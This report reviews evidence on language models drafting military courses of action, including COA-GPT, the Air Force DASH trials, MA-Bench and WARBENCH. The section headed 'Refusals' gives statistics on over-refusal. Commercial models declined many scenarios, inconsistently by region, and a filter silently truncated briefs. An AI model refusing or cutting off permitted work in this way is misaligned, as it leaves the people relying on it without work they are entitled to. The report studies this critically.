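The 3.4 percent figure compares two different jobs. The expert steered the units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start and never changed it. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is why COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. But the test also helped COA-GPT. Much of the final plan came from a person, whose second comment set the grouping, the targets and the use of one bridge. The enemy held fixed positions, with one unit on a set patrol, and did not adapt. The scoring also counts getting one more unit over a bridge as making up for losing one, which a commander might not accept.

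Scores varied less after each comment, as expected when a person dictates more of the plan. Nobody compared the courses of action (COAs) by axis, main effort or timing, so it is unknown how much they differed. Each prompt called for a single COA and apparently did not include the earlier ones, so the model could not deliberately make them different.

### Retrieval, and a test on the invasion of Sicily

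COA-GPT's whole problem fitted into one prompt. A real headquarters holds far more text, so most current systems add retrieval. A search program splits the documents into passages, finds those that best match the question and puts only those in the model's context. The model can then use that morning's reports, and the planner can trace a statement to its source. The main weakness is that the search can miss relevant passages. If an engineer at Arden has written "wading site" and the search looks for "crossing", the passage about the ford may not reach the model.

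*A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, by Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, describes an early 2024 evaluation of two planning tools for Machine Speed Command and Control, a British defense research project. The scenario was the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943. For a given event or decision, the first tool listed the groups with an interest in it and how each might see it. It used Falcon 40B, a language model that the team ran on its own computers, and took 10 to 15 minutes to answer. The second tool proposed "decisive conditions", the changes in the situation that an operation must bring about to reach its end state.

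Two former operational planners worked through parts of mission analysis with the tools. The first tool identified groups the planners had not considered and led them to discuss how those groups might react. The second produced some new and useful ideas, but the planners judged others to be poor. It should have started from the weak points they had identified in the situation, but it had too little data on these, so it worked mainly from the end state. At Arden, the equivalent would be to propose "the enemy can no longer stop the crossing", which restates the aim without suggesting how to achieve it. The planners spent extra time working out where such suggestions had come from.

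Turner and colleagues concluded that planners and tools did better together than either would have alone. They had no comparison group, so this conclusion rests on their observations and the two planners' accounts. Both planners belonged to the research team, had led an earlier planning week on the same scenario and had helped write the tools' input data. Colleagues also did by hand what unfinished parts of the software were meant to do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and want the next evaluation to use a new scenario, planners who have never seen it, and time pressure. A new scenario would also help because language models were probably trained on many histories of the Sicily campaign, so a good suggestion might just repeat what happened.

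They think accuracy is the wrong measure for this kind of planning, because nobody can know in advance that a decisive condition is correct, and a suggestion is useful if it makes planners think. That is reasonable for ideas, but a drafted plan also contains figures, such as how much cargo a port can handle, and those have to be correct.

### Agents, calculators and simulations

Many newer designs divide the work among agents. An agent is a model with its own instructions and documents, and often with permission to use other software. One agent might draft the course of action, a second play the enemy and a third check the supplies. This keeps each agent's context short, but the first agent's mistakes are passed on to the others.

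A language model can write that 1st Battalion will reach the Arden bridge at 0800 without dividing the distance, 18 km, by the marching speed, 6 km an hour. A careful design therefore makes the model send both figures to a calculator, or the whole course of action to a simulation. This corrects the arithmetic, but the arrival time may still be wrong if the battalion marches at a different speed.

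Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a complete South Korean system for generating courses of action (COAs). A language model would read the higher headquarters' order, other models would analyze the terrain and the enemy, and wargame models suited to the size of the unit would test the COAs. Park and colleagues present a design without test results, and they add that military secrecy makes it hard to tell how far similar systems have progressed elsewhere.

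The American program closest to this design is Thunderforge. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies, announced it in March 2025. Scale AI, the main contractor, said the system would serve Indo-Pacific Command and European Command first, using language models from Microsoft and simulation software from Anduril, a weapons company. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it would automate staff processes, help draft plans and run wargames of alternative courses of action. Scale AI has since described a goal of having agents run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions, but it has not published results.

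### Tools that staffs already have

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, ship and aircraft tracks, and intelligence reports on one screen. It links each record to the real object it describes, such as an aircraft or a base, which gives language models organized data. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version was fully operational, and about 550 people have used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

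The models inside Maven have changed. The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's models after the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying that all the Maven work had moved to other suppliers months earlier. Michael said users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster, but he gave no measurements. When a model is replaced, planners who have learned where it tends to go wrong may have to start again with the next one.

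GenAI.mil gives the wider workforce access to commercial models for unclassified work. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* cites Michael as saying that fewer than 50,000 of the Pentagon's three million people used AI in their jobs in fall 2025. CDO Magazine reported that by spring 2026, more than 1.3 million had used GenAI.mil within five months and had set up hundreds of thousands of agents.

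Those counts are weak evidence about planning. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in any product they have not run through AI at least once, so some of the use is compulsory. Another, who could not build agents on the platform or connect it to an inbox, said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

Agent Network, launched in June 2026, is more ambitious. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, an announcement by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building it with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The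 announcement is mostly about targeting and stresses that commanders make every decision. MeriTalk reports that the department also intends Agent Network to support operational planning.

The department promised rigorous testing, but no results appear to be public. An intelligence security official from outside the program told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge across the department (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

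The evidence elsewhere is thinner. NATO ACT, the alliance command that develops new methods, tried out Onebrief, a web-based planning tool, with NATO planners. Its summary reports strong interest but gives no timings or grades. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has proposed but not tried out AI tools for ammunition resupply and for the 72-hour air planning cycle.

### The 2026 Iran campaign

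The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, in February 2026. Public discussion of AI in such campaigns mostly concerns target lists. Park and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic's Claude was used within Maven to help analyze intelligence and rank potential targets during military operations, though they do not name the campaign. A target list covers only what forces could strike, which is one part of an operational plan.

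The best-documented planning use in the Iran campaign is in logistics. For *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, Vincent (2026) interviewed Ryan Samuelson, the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command. When the campaign began, the command moved data scientists from another building onto its operations center floor. Officers brought them problems, and the data scientists aimed to deliver a first working tool within 24 hours. They built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, all inside Maven.

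One tool read incoming State Department cables and summarized those that might affect transport, such as cables about access to bases or permission to fly over a country. Another used the command's data on flights and cargo. When the commander asked each morning what had happened overnight, this tool summarized the movements and counted the late ones in about 15 seconds. Samuelson said this had previously taken four or five people several hours.

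Planners used these tools to learn about the situation, which is part of mission analysis. No public account appears to describe a language model drafting a course of action for the campaign, although any such use would be secret. Samuelson described the time saved but not any errors. The serious error here would be an omission. If the summary left out a cable withdrawing a country's permission for overflights, planners would keep using routes that were no longer open to them. Someone would have to read the cables the tool left out to find out how often that happens.

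### DASH 2: 6,000 answers in an hour

The US Air Force has published the most numbers, from a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH. In DASH 2, held in July 2025, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to build tools for the narrow task of choosing which available weapon system should attack a given target. Battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, did the task with and without the tools.

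Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is over 300 solutions per problem, which would take a person five hours to check at a minute each. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the tools ranked their answers. A battle manager could therefore look at only the first few, but the ranking would then determine which options the manager saw. Nobody reported how much the 6,000 solutions differed in substance, and a change of one aircraft may have been enough to count as a new solution.

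Estimates of how much faster the tools were than people range from 16 to 400 times. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, said the machines were 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three options and the tools took about eight seconds to produce ten, which is 120 times faster per set of options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per option and got 400.

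The software made errors about as often as people did, according to Ohlund. One vendor's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and Ohlund said that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, a set of three independent options would include at least one flawed option about two times in three. The errors were subtle. In The War Zone, Claude gave the example of a tool that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking cloudy weather into account. An error like that can spoil every option at once, because the tool can overlook the weather in all of them.

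### DASH 3: 97 percent against 48

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved from choosing weapons to building courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives the results.

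| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce COAs | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| COAs judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The Air Force judged the courses of action (COAs) itself. It has not published its criteria, the number of COAs, or whether the judges knew which ones came from machines. Henley's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The article describes the tools as "up to 90% faster", but cutting the time from 19 minutes to under one minute saves about 95 percent.

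The 97 percent figure is for the best tool only. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The company behind that tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance into a form its software could use, Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The operators had to work from the original documents. If every new problem needs such preparation, the hours it takes should be included in the comparison with the 19 minutes.

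Picking out the best tool also inflates the result. Suppose seven tools each produced viable COAs 85 percent of the time, and the judges saw 30 COAs from each. The highest score among the seven would average about 93 percent by chance alone. The Air Force has not released the other tools' results, which would show how large this effect is.

The 48 percent figure needs equally careful interpretation. Ohlund said that the organizers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but had to plan with ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems and data. In DASH 2, people and software had made errors at similar rates on a narrower task, so unfamiliarity may account for much of the gap. Still, real crises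 also bring unfamiliar problems, and a tool that retains 20 pages of new material has an advantage over people who forget it.

It is unclear how much of this concerns language models. Henley mentions them as a particular risk, and reports that the organizers watched for hallucinations (made-up outputs) and saw none. The Air Force has not named the companies or the tools that used language models. The 97 percent figure could come from a conventional optimization program, so it should not count as evidence about language models until the Air Force identifies the software.

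DASH 3 also did not retest the known weakness from DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people introduced it by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed. The experiment therefore did not show whether the best tool had learned to avoid infrared weapons under cloud.

Ohlund cautioned that no tool was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can carry out. A participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

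In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in sequence. The first identified what was happening, the second matched forces to it, and the third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports a battle manager's statement that a team could complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take. The analysis was still under way, and the Air Force gave no figure for validity. That figure will matter more for a chain than for a single tool. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and an error in any one spoils the result, the chain is right 73 percent of the time.

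### Fourteen students against two

A trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College used language models and was closer to ordinary staff work. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley 2026) describes how 14 students did mission analysis in the usual way while two others built agents to do it on Palantir's Vantage platform.

The first agent read the order, doctrine and commander's guidance, and listed tasks, assumptions, limits and risks. The second handled only intelligence: terrain, likely enemy actions and gaps in what the staff knew. The third combined their work into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement. A fourth turned everything into slides without seeing the original documents. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their instructions.

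The 14 students took about five hours, although the times that Weist and Kepley list for analysis, slides and half an hour of rehearsal add up to five and a half. The pair took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products, with no separate time for checking. That is about 70 person-hours for the students and four for the pair.

Weist and Kepley rated the machine's brief 60 percent "equivalent" to the human one, and 90 percent when slides that relied on graphics were excluded. The intelligence agent could describe a map but not draw one, and its section scored 30 percent. If every slide counted equally and the graphic slides all scored about 30 percent, they would make up half of the brief, and the 90 percent rating would cover only the other half.

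A score of 100 percent meant an exact match with the human product, so equivalence is a poor measure of plan quality. If the student staff at Arden had overlooked the southern ford, a machine brief that also omitted it would have matched perfectly, while one that included it would have lost points. Weist and Kepley thought the machine's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students', but a strict reading of the scale would lower the machine's score for that difference. They do not say who gave the ratings or whether the raters knew which brief was which. The comparison also involved only one team on each side and one scenario, so it cannot separate the effect of the software from the skill of the people.

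The omissions in the machine's brief are more informative than the percentages. The brief lacked some elements, including risk assessments, and Weist and Kepley traced this to gaps in the agents' instructions. A complete human brief on the same problem was available for comparison, but a staff that had replaced its own mission analysis with the machine's would not have had one.

Weist and Kepley acknowledge that officers may trust polished text too readily and lose skills, but say human checking and training would deal with this. The trial did not test whether they would. It could also have measured human understanding with little effort, by asking each group to replan without its brief. The 14 students had spent hours on the problem, while the pair had spent half their time building agents.

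Results like these encourage proposals for smaller staffs. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) argue that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. A smaller staff is easier to disperse and hide. But they warn that a headquarters also needs spare people to keep working when a network fails or a section chief is lost. They want the Pentagon to try the idea in one headquarters first.

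### The missing study behind "36 percent faster"

Another widely circulated figure would be valuable if it could be checked. *Media Monitor* (2026), an item on the site Newsroom America, credits Breaking Defense with a report that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work as good as or better than that of control groups. It attributes the test only to "a leading defense research organization." The item also describes Thunderforge and promotes an e-book by Scale AI, the program's main contractor.

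The figure also appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One offering the e-book. The page cites no study. Searches turn up no report of the underlying test, no named organization, and no account of how many teams took part, what they planned or who graded them. The test's link to Thunderforge is also uncertain, because *Media Monitor* mentions both together but does not say that the teams used Thunderforge.

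*Media Monitor* applies the 36 percent to mission analysis, but Scale AI's page broadens it to "strategic and operational planning time". If mission analysis takes a third of planning time, finishing it in 36 percent less time shortens the whole job by 12 percent. The phrase "36 percent faster" is also ambiguous. A five-hour mission analysis would take 3.2 hours if the time fell by 36 percent, or 3.7 hours if the pace rose by 36 percent.

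The claim could be true. It is far more modest than the speedups from DASH, and a test with control groups and graded output would be better designed than most in this field. But there is no study to read, so the claim rests only on the contractor's advertising.

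## What language models get wrong when they plan

Scale AI, which uses the 36 percent figure in its advertising, has also published a test of mission analysis. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had twenty language models write mission analyses for ten invented crises. They released the documents, briefs and grades, so outsiders can check the test.

### Ten crises and 1,257 requirements

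For each crisis, a model received ten to twelve documents, such as the initiating order, intelligence summaries, a country study, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. Planning experts wrote these packets around real countries and left some reports unconfirmed and some figures contradictory. From each packet, the model wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words covering twelve parts of mission analysis. In one crisis, Gulf Guardian, the president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians, and the staff must also plan for regime change, which nobody has approved.

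Experts also wrote 74 to 170 requirements for each crisis, 1,257 in all. Each is a yes-or-no question about the brief. Some depend on a fact from a single document, such as the no-fly zone. Others require the model to combine several facts, or to infer something that isn't in any document, such as the tension between protecting civilians now and planning for regime change. About one requirement in eight describes a mistake, such as treating a moderate-confidence assessment as a confirmed fact.

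Each requirement carries a weight. Meeting one earns 9, 5 or 2 points, depending on its importance, and making a wrong move costs 5 or 9. The score is:

S = (points earned − points lost) ÷ (points available)

For Arden, an invented list of four requirements might produce these scores:

| Requirement | Weight | Brief A | Brief B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the bridge must be captured intact | +9 | Yes | Yes |
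| Notes that the enemy reserve could reach the bridge first | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that 1st Battalion must refuel before it starts | +2 | No | Yes |
| Treats the reserve's last reported position as certain | −9 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 14 ÷ 16 = 0.88 | (16 − 9) ÷ 16 = 0.44 |

Brief B covers everything but scores half as much as Brief A. A brief with the wrong move that met no requirements would score −0.56.

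### What the briefs left out

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right, with each wrong move it avoided counted as a right item, and scored 0.57. The weakest, Google's Gemma 4 31B, got 38 percent right and scored 0.30. With only ten crises, the scores are uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the ranking of models with close scores is unreliable.

Models met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document answered, 49 percent of those that combined several facts, and 33 percent of those that called for inference. They also did much better on some parts of the brief than on others:

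| Part of the brief | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the force must and must not do | 72% |
| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% |
| Forces and resources | 41% |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38% |
| Information the commander will need | 31% |

The last two rows concern future decisions. At Arden, a decision point might be whether to switch to the southern ford if the enemy's tanks move early, and the commander would need scouts to report that movement in time. In one Gulf Guardian brief, Claude Opus 5 included a question about whether an aircraft carrier group would be available, but not one about whether the forces for operations ashore would be ready. It also did not connect the carrier question to the recommendation that depended on the answer.

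About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. Another 8 percent were incomplete answers, fewer than 2 percent were false or unsupported statements, and a keyword search could not classify most of the rest. One paragraph of the packet names seven governments that had offered help with Gulf Guardian. In another failure from the same brief, Claude Opus 5 cited that paragraph three times but wrote only "willing regional partners". An officer who checked the citations would find nothing wrong, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that few reviewers would notice that the names were missing.

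However, the benchmark's design inflates the share of omissions. Most requirements are for the brief to include something, so a brief usually fails them by leaving it out. The grader, another language model (OpenAI's GPT-5.6), was not given the packet, so a brief with a made-up figure for a port's capacity would lose points only if a requirement covered that figure. MA-Bench is therefore good evidence that models leave out a lot, but weak evidence that they seldom make things up.

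Each model also averaged three to five wrong moves per brief, about two of them critical. Wrong moves were most common in the section on known facts, where models made 44 percent of the mistakes on the experts' list. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves but ranked fifth overall, so the model that covers the most does not necessarily make the fewest wrong moves.

The length limit caused some omissions. The prompt warned that graders would discard anything after 3,000 words, yet Claude Opus 5 exceeded the limit in 27 of its 30 briefs. Without the limit, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.70. But GPT-6 Astra wrote three times as much to gain 0.08, and longer briefs take more time to read. The limit also does not explain the weak sections on decision points and information needs, because briefs that stayed within it did just as badly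 on them. Giving the models more reasoning time changed scores by at most 0.08 and sometimes lowered them.

### How far to trust the scores

MA-Bench has no human briefs for comparison, because a planning team would need a week or more to write each one. We therefore don't know whether a real staff would meet, say, 90 percent of the requirements or 50 percent. The staffs in Fallesen's review skipped steps, which is a reason not to assume the higher figure.

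Four trained planners graded a sample of 190 items to check the grading model. They split evenly on 26, and the model's grades matched the majority's on 78 percent of the rest. For wrong moves, the model's grades differed from the majority's on about a third of the items. Some of this disagreement came from confusing wording in the requirements, 13 of which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected. The count of three to five wrong moves is still less reliable than the finding on omissions.

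Every model worked from a single prompt, without follow-up questions or revision. Using a system of several agents, or having a planner question the model about decision points, might produce better results. Several of the companies have since released newer models.

Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, which sells planning software. The company's *Agentic Warfare* calls it the "first-choice partner" for bringing AI to the Department of War. Low scores for plain models could help Scale AI sell systems built around those models. Meta, which makes the top-ranked model, also bought 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025. But grading models from OpenAI and Google both ranked Meta's model first, and anyone can regrade the published briefs.

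Language models did much better when faculty at the US Army War College (2026) gave them the college's final oral examination. The faculty examined ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, and no examiner failed any of them. The two results are compatible because examiners choose the questions in an oral examination, whereas much of the work in mission analysis is thinking of what to ask.

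### Missing reports, false reports and the laws of war

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how models make decisions when much of the information is missing or wrong, in *WARBENCH*. In January and February 2026, they gave nine models 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three were leading commercial models of the time (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three were large open models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 4 Maverick), and three were small enough to run on a laptop. Three of the nine also scored each decision from 0 to 1 on targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops.

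Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with complete information. Its score fell to 0.74 when Li and colleagues deleted 40 percent of the sentences and to 0.52 when they deleted 60 percent. Conflicting reports lowered the score more than deletions did, to 0.48 when they replaced 40 percent of the information.

Any staff would make worse choices with most of its information missing, and Li and colleagues did not test any people. The way the models handled the gaps is more worrying. They did not become more cautious or ask for clarification. If troop numbers were among the few facts left, they often just compared the numbers. When two reports conflicted, they tended to choose one arbitrarily and ignore the other. Suppose one scout at Arden reports the enemy's tanks north of the river and another sees them driving toward the ford. A plan based only on the first report would be worded as confidently as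 one based on complete information. Li and colleagues identified these patterns by reading the answers and do not say how often each occurred.

They also measured how often each model's decisions complied with the laws of war. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92 percent of the cases where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 89 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 percent. The most common violation was disproportionate force, followed by attacks on protected sites. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the laptop models, complied in 31 percent of cases, and in 7.5 percent after it was compressed to save memory. A field headquarters that loses its network might have to fall back on a model of that size.

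Models that identified more of the legal limits also violated fewer. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from overlooking a limit, which would make them another kind of omission. But the comparison covers only nine models, and the pattern could mean just that stronger models are better at both identifying limits and obeying them. Turning on reasoning mode raised compliance by about four percentage points on average, apparently because the model then wrote out the legal limits before deciding.

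The legal results deserve more weight than the tactical ones because experts in military law wrote the checklists for both. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) graded all the answers, including their own. In a check on 27 scenarios, their legal verdicts matched those of human experts 85 to 93 percent of the time.

### Refusals

Commercial models sometimes refuse to help with military questions. In MA-Bench, the maker's content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence, without any message, in all five briefs for one of the ten crises and four of five for another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded the fragments as they stood, and the model scored 0.43. Without the fragments, it would have scored 0.51, level with Claude Opus 5.

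If a brief stops in mid-sentence, an officer reading it will notice, but the next agent in a chain might treat it as complete and carry on.

In WARBENCH, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent of scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 8 percent. Refusal rates were a poor guide to legal care, since Claude refused least of the three but complied with the law most often. All three refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any based on similarly violent conflicts in the former Soviet Union. A staff's tool could therefore work in exercises set in one region but refuse requests during a real crisis in another. Neither benchmark tested versions built for governments, which may have different filters.

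### Do models keep proposing the same plan?

Most research on whether models repeat themselves uses everyday requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers to each request from every model. A program scored the similarity of each pair of answers, with 1 for identical texts and about 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. In 79 percent of cases, answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warned that combining several models might therefore add little variety.

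Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that two answers to the same request always share a topic and a format. Even pairs that expressed different ideas scored about 0.7 for similarity, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained, but less than the first paper implied. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80 percent of the answers included a river.

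People might choose the river just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most of their paid volunteers had used a language model. Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought* describes a study that compared people and models on tasks such as finding new uses for household objects, and found the models' answers much more alike. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some kinds of text, varied more than the writing they were supposed to match.

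Similarity scores are also a poor substitute for D, the measure of option diversity used for Arden. Two orders that differ only in the words "north road" and "southern ford" are almost identical as texts, but a commander would see two different plans. Suppose that for each of the four Arden choices (axis, main effort, start and forces), a model produces its usual option 80 percent of the time and one alternative otherwise. Any two of its plans then differ on a given choice with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32, so D averages 0.32. If the north road is the usual axis, three separate requests would all produce it about half the time. If a different prompt lowered the usual option's share to 60 percent, D would average 0.48, and all three plans would use the north road about one time in five.

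Rewording a prompt can make a model repeat its most common idea less often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unexpected imagery, or told the model to avoid what other models would say, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 percent. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and nobody checked whether the answers were still good. On this evidence, a better prompt would make a model suggest the ford more often if it already did so occasionally, but might not help if it never did.

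Asking for all the options at once seems to produce more variety than asking repeatedly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that one prompt asking for the whole list gave the most varied answers. COA-GPT, by contrast, requested one course of action at a time. Asking for several options together may reduce accuracy, however. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 test of mathematical reasoning, asking for several solution methods left Gemini's perfect score unchanged and slightly improved GPT's. Claude's score fell substantially, even though one correct method was enough to count as a success.

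Liu and colleagues also tested mixtures of models, using 18 older open ones. They scored each set of 50 answers on how many were both different and good, as a percentage of the best possible set. On real users' questions, the best single model scored 23.8 percent, and taking half the answers from each of the two best models scored 25.6. On another set of questions, the same approach lowered the score from 47.0 to 45.6. Picking the best model for each of the real users' questions would have scored 33.0 percent, but that requires knowing in advance which model will do best. A program trained to predict this scored 26.3. Mixing models can therefore help a little, but a second model may not add different ideas.

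Nobody appears to have published such a test on military courses of action (COAs) written by current models. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues come closest in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026). Their benchmark measures the variety in a set of COAs, but the programs they tested assembled COAs by random sampling. They also built a version that uses a language model but did not evaluate it. The reported DASH 2 results include a count of solutions, in the thousands, but not how much the solutions differed. No published system seems to sort a language model's COAs into families as FOX-GA did with its own.

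Planners who have worked with models are more enthusiastic. According to a War on the Rocks article on lessons from operational planning teams, models are most obviously useful when a team is generating ideas. That can be true even if models give different users similar ideas. A staff that has only its best option, a look-alike and a throwaway may get a new idea from a model, even though every other staff using that model gets the same one. An enemy could also give the model a similar problem and see what it suggests.

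### Different plans from the same packet

A model that keeps returning to the same idea can still write a different plan each time, because it picks each word partly at random and a small early difference can change the rest of the plan.

In tests, older models' answers varied widely between runs. For *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They collected 20 answers at a time, and some of the recommended actions had almost nothing in common. Rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the model's randomness did. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, and political advice leaves more room for variation than a plan for a river crossing.

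More recent work outside the military finds that repeated plans share an outline but differ in their details. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent wrote 30 research plans from the same document. The plans overlapped substantially but did not all include the same methods. Plans by Fable, the stronger of two models, listed more options than Sonnet's but rarely included one that Sonnet had missed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in office tasks, where repeated runs used the same tools in the same order but entered different values.

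Those values matter in a war plan. Two drafts for Arden might both use the north road and shell the enemy's route, but one might stop the guns at 0730 and the other at 0830. The drafts would look the same in a briefing, but if the guns stopped at 0730, the tanks would resume their advance before 1st Battalion reached the bridge.

Variation between briefs is a fault when it affects facts. Another of Claude Opus 5's three Gulf Guardian briefs did name all seven governments, so whether the staff learned who had offered help depended on which brief it received. But variation also makes it possible to find omissions by combining briefs. If a model includes an item half the time at random, at least one of three briefs will contain it 88 percent of the time. If the model misses the same items every time, extra briefs won't recover them. Combining briefs also combines their mistakes. A wrong move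 with a 27 percent chance of appearing in one brief has a 61 percent chance of appearing in at least one of three. MA-Bench includes at least three briefs per model for each crisis, so researchers could measure both effects from the published grades. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues averaged the scores and did not report what the combined briefs contained.

When a commander wants options, variation between a model's runs helps if it changes the main choices. A second run that proposes crossing at the ford offers a real alternative, but one that only moves a battery gives the staff more to read without adding a useful option. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) report that Microsoft's Copilot changed its suggestions from one day to the next for no apparent reason. They called this inconsistency a major concern for military use, but thought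 unpredictable answers could make training scenarios more realistic.

Variation also makes it harder to update a plan. If a staff changes the start time and asks for a new draft, some of the differences will come from the new time and others from chance. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) separated the two for financial advice. Repeating the same prompt moved the recommended share of stocks by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Changing a household's stated tolerance for risk moved it by 24 to 35 points. A planning staff could make the same comparison by running the old packet twice before running the new one. If the two old drafts differ from each other as much as they differ from the new one, the staff cannot tell what changing the start time did.

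## Rules and procedures for checking machine-drafted plans

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior approval for most weapons that would select their own targets, once before development and again before use. It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and new tests when the software changes. None of these requirements apply to a program that drafts war plans, because the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

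The boundary is less clear when a program ranks targets. The Department of Defense counts a weapon system as semi-autonomous if it identifies or prioritizes possible targets but leaves the choice to an operator. Software such as Maven does similar work, but a program that only sends a list to a headquarters may not count as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Even that change would probably not cover a program that chooses between routes such as the north road and the southern ford.

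### American rules on planning programs

The Department of War (2026) included planning programs in its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, mainly to get them into use faster. One of the strategy's lead projects, Agent Network, covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Under the strategy, the department's AI office must arrange with suppliers for new models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission.

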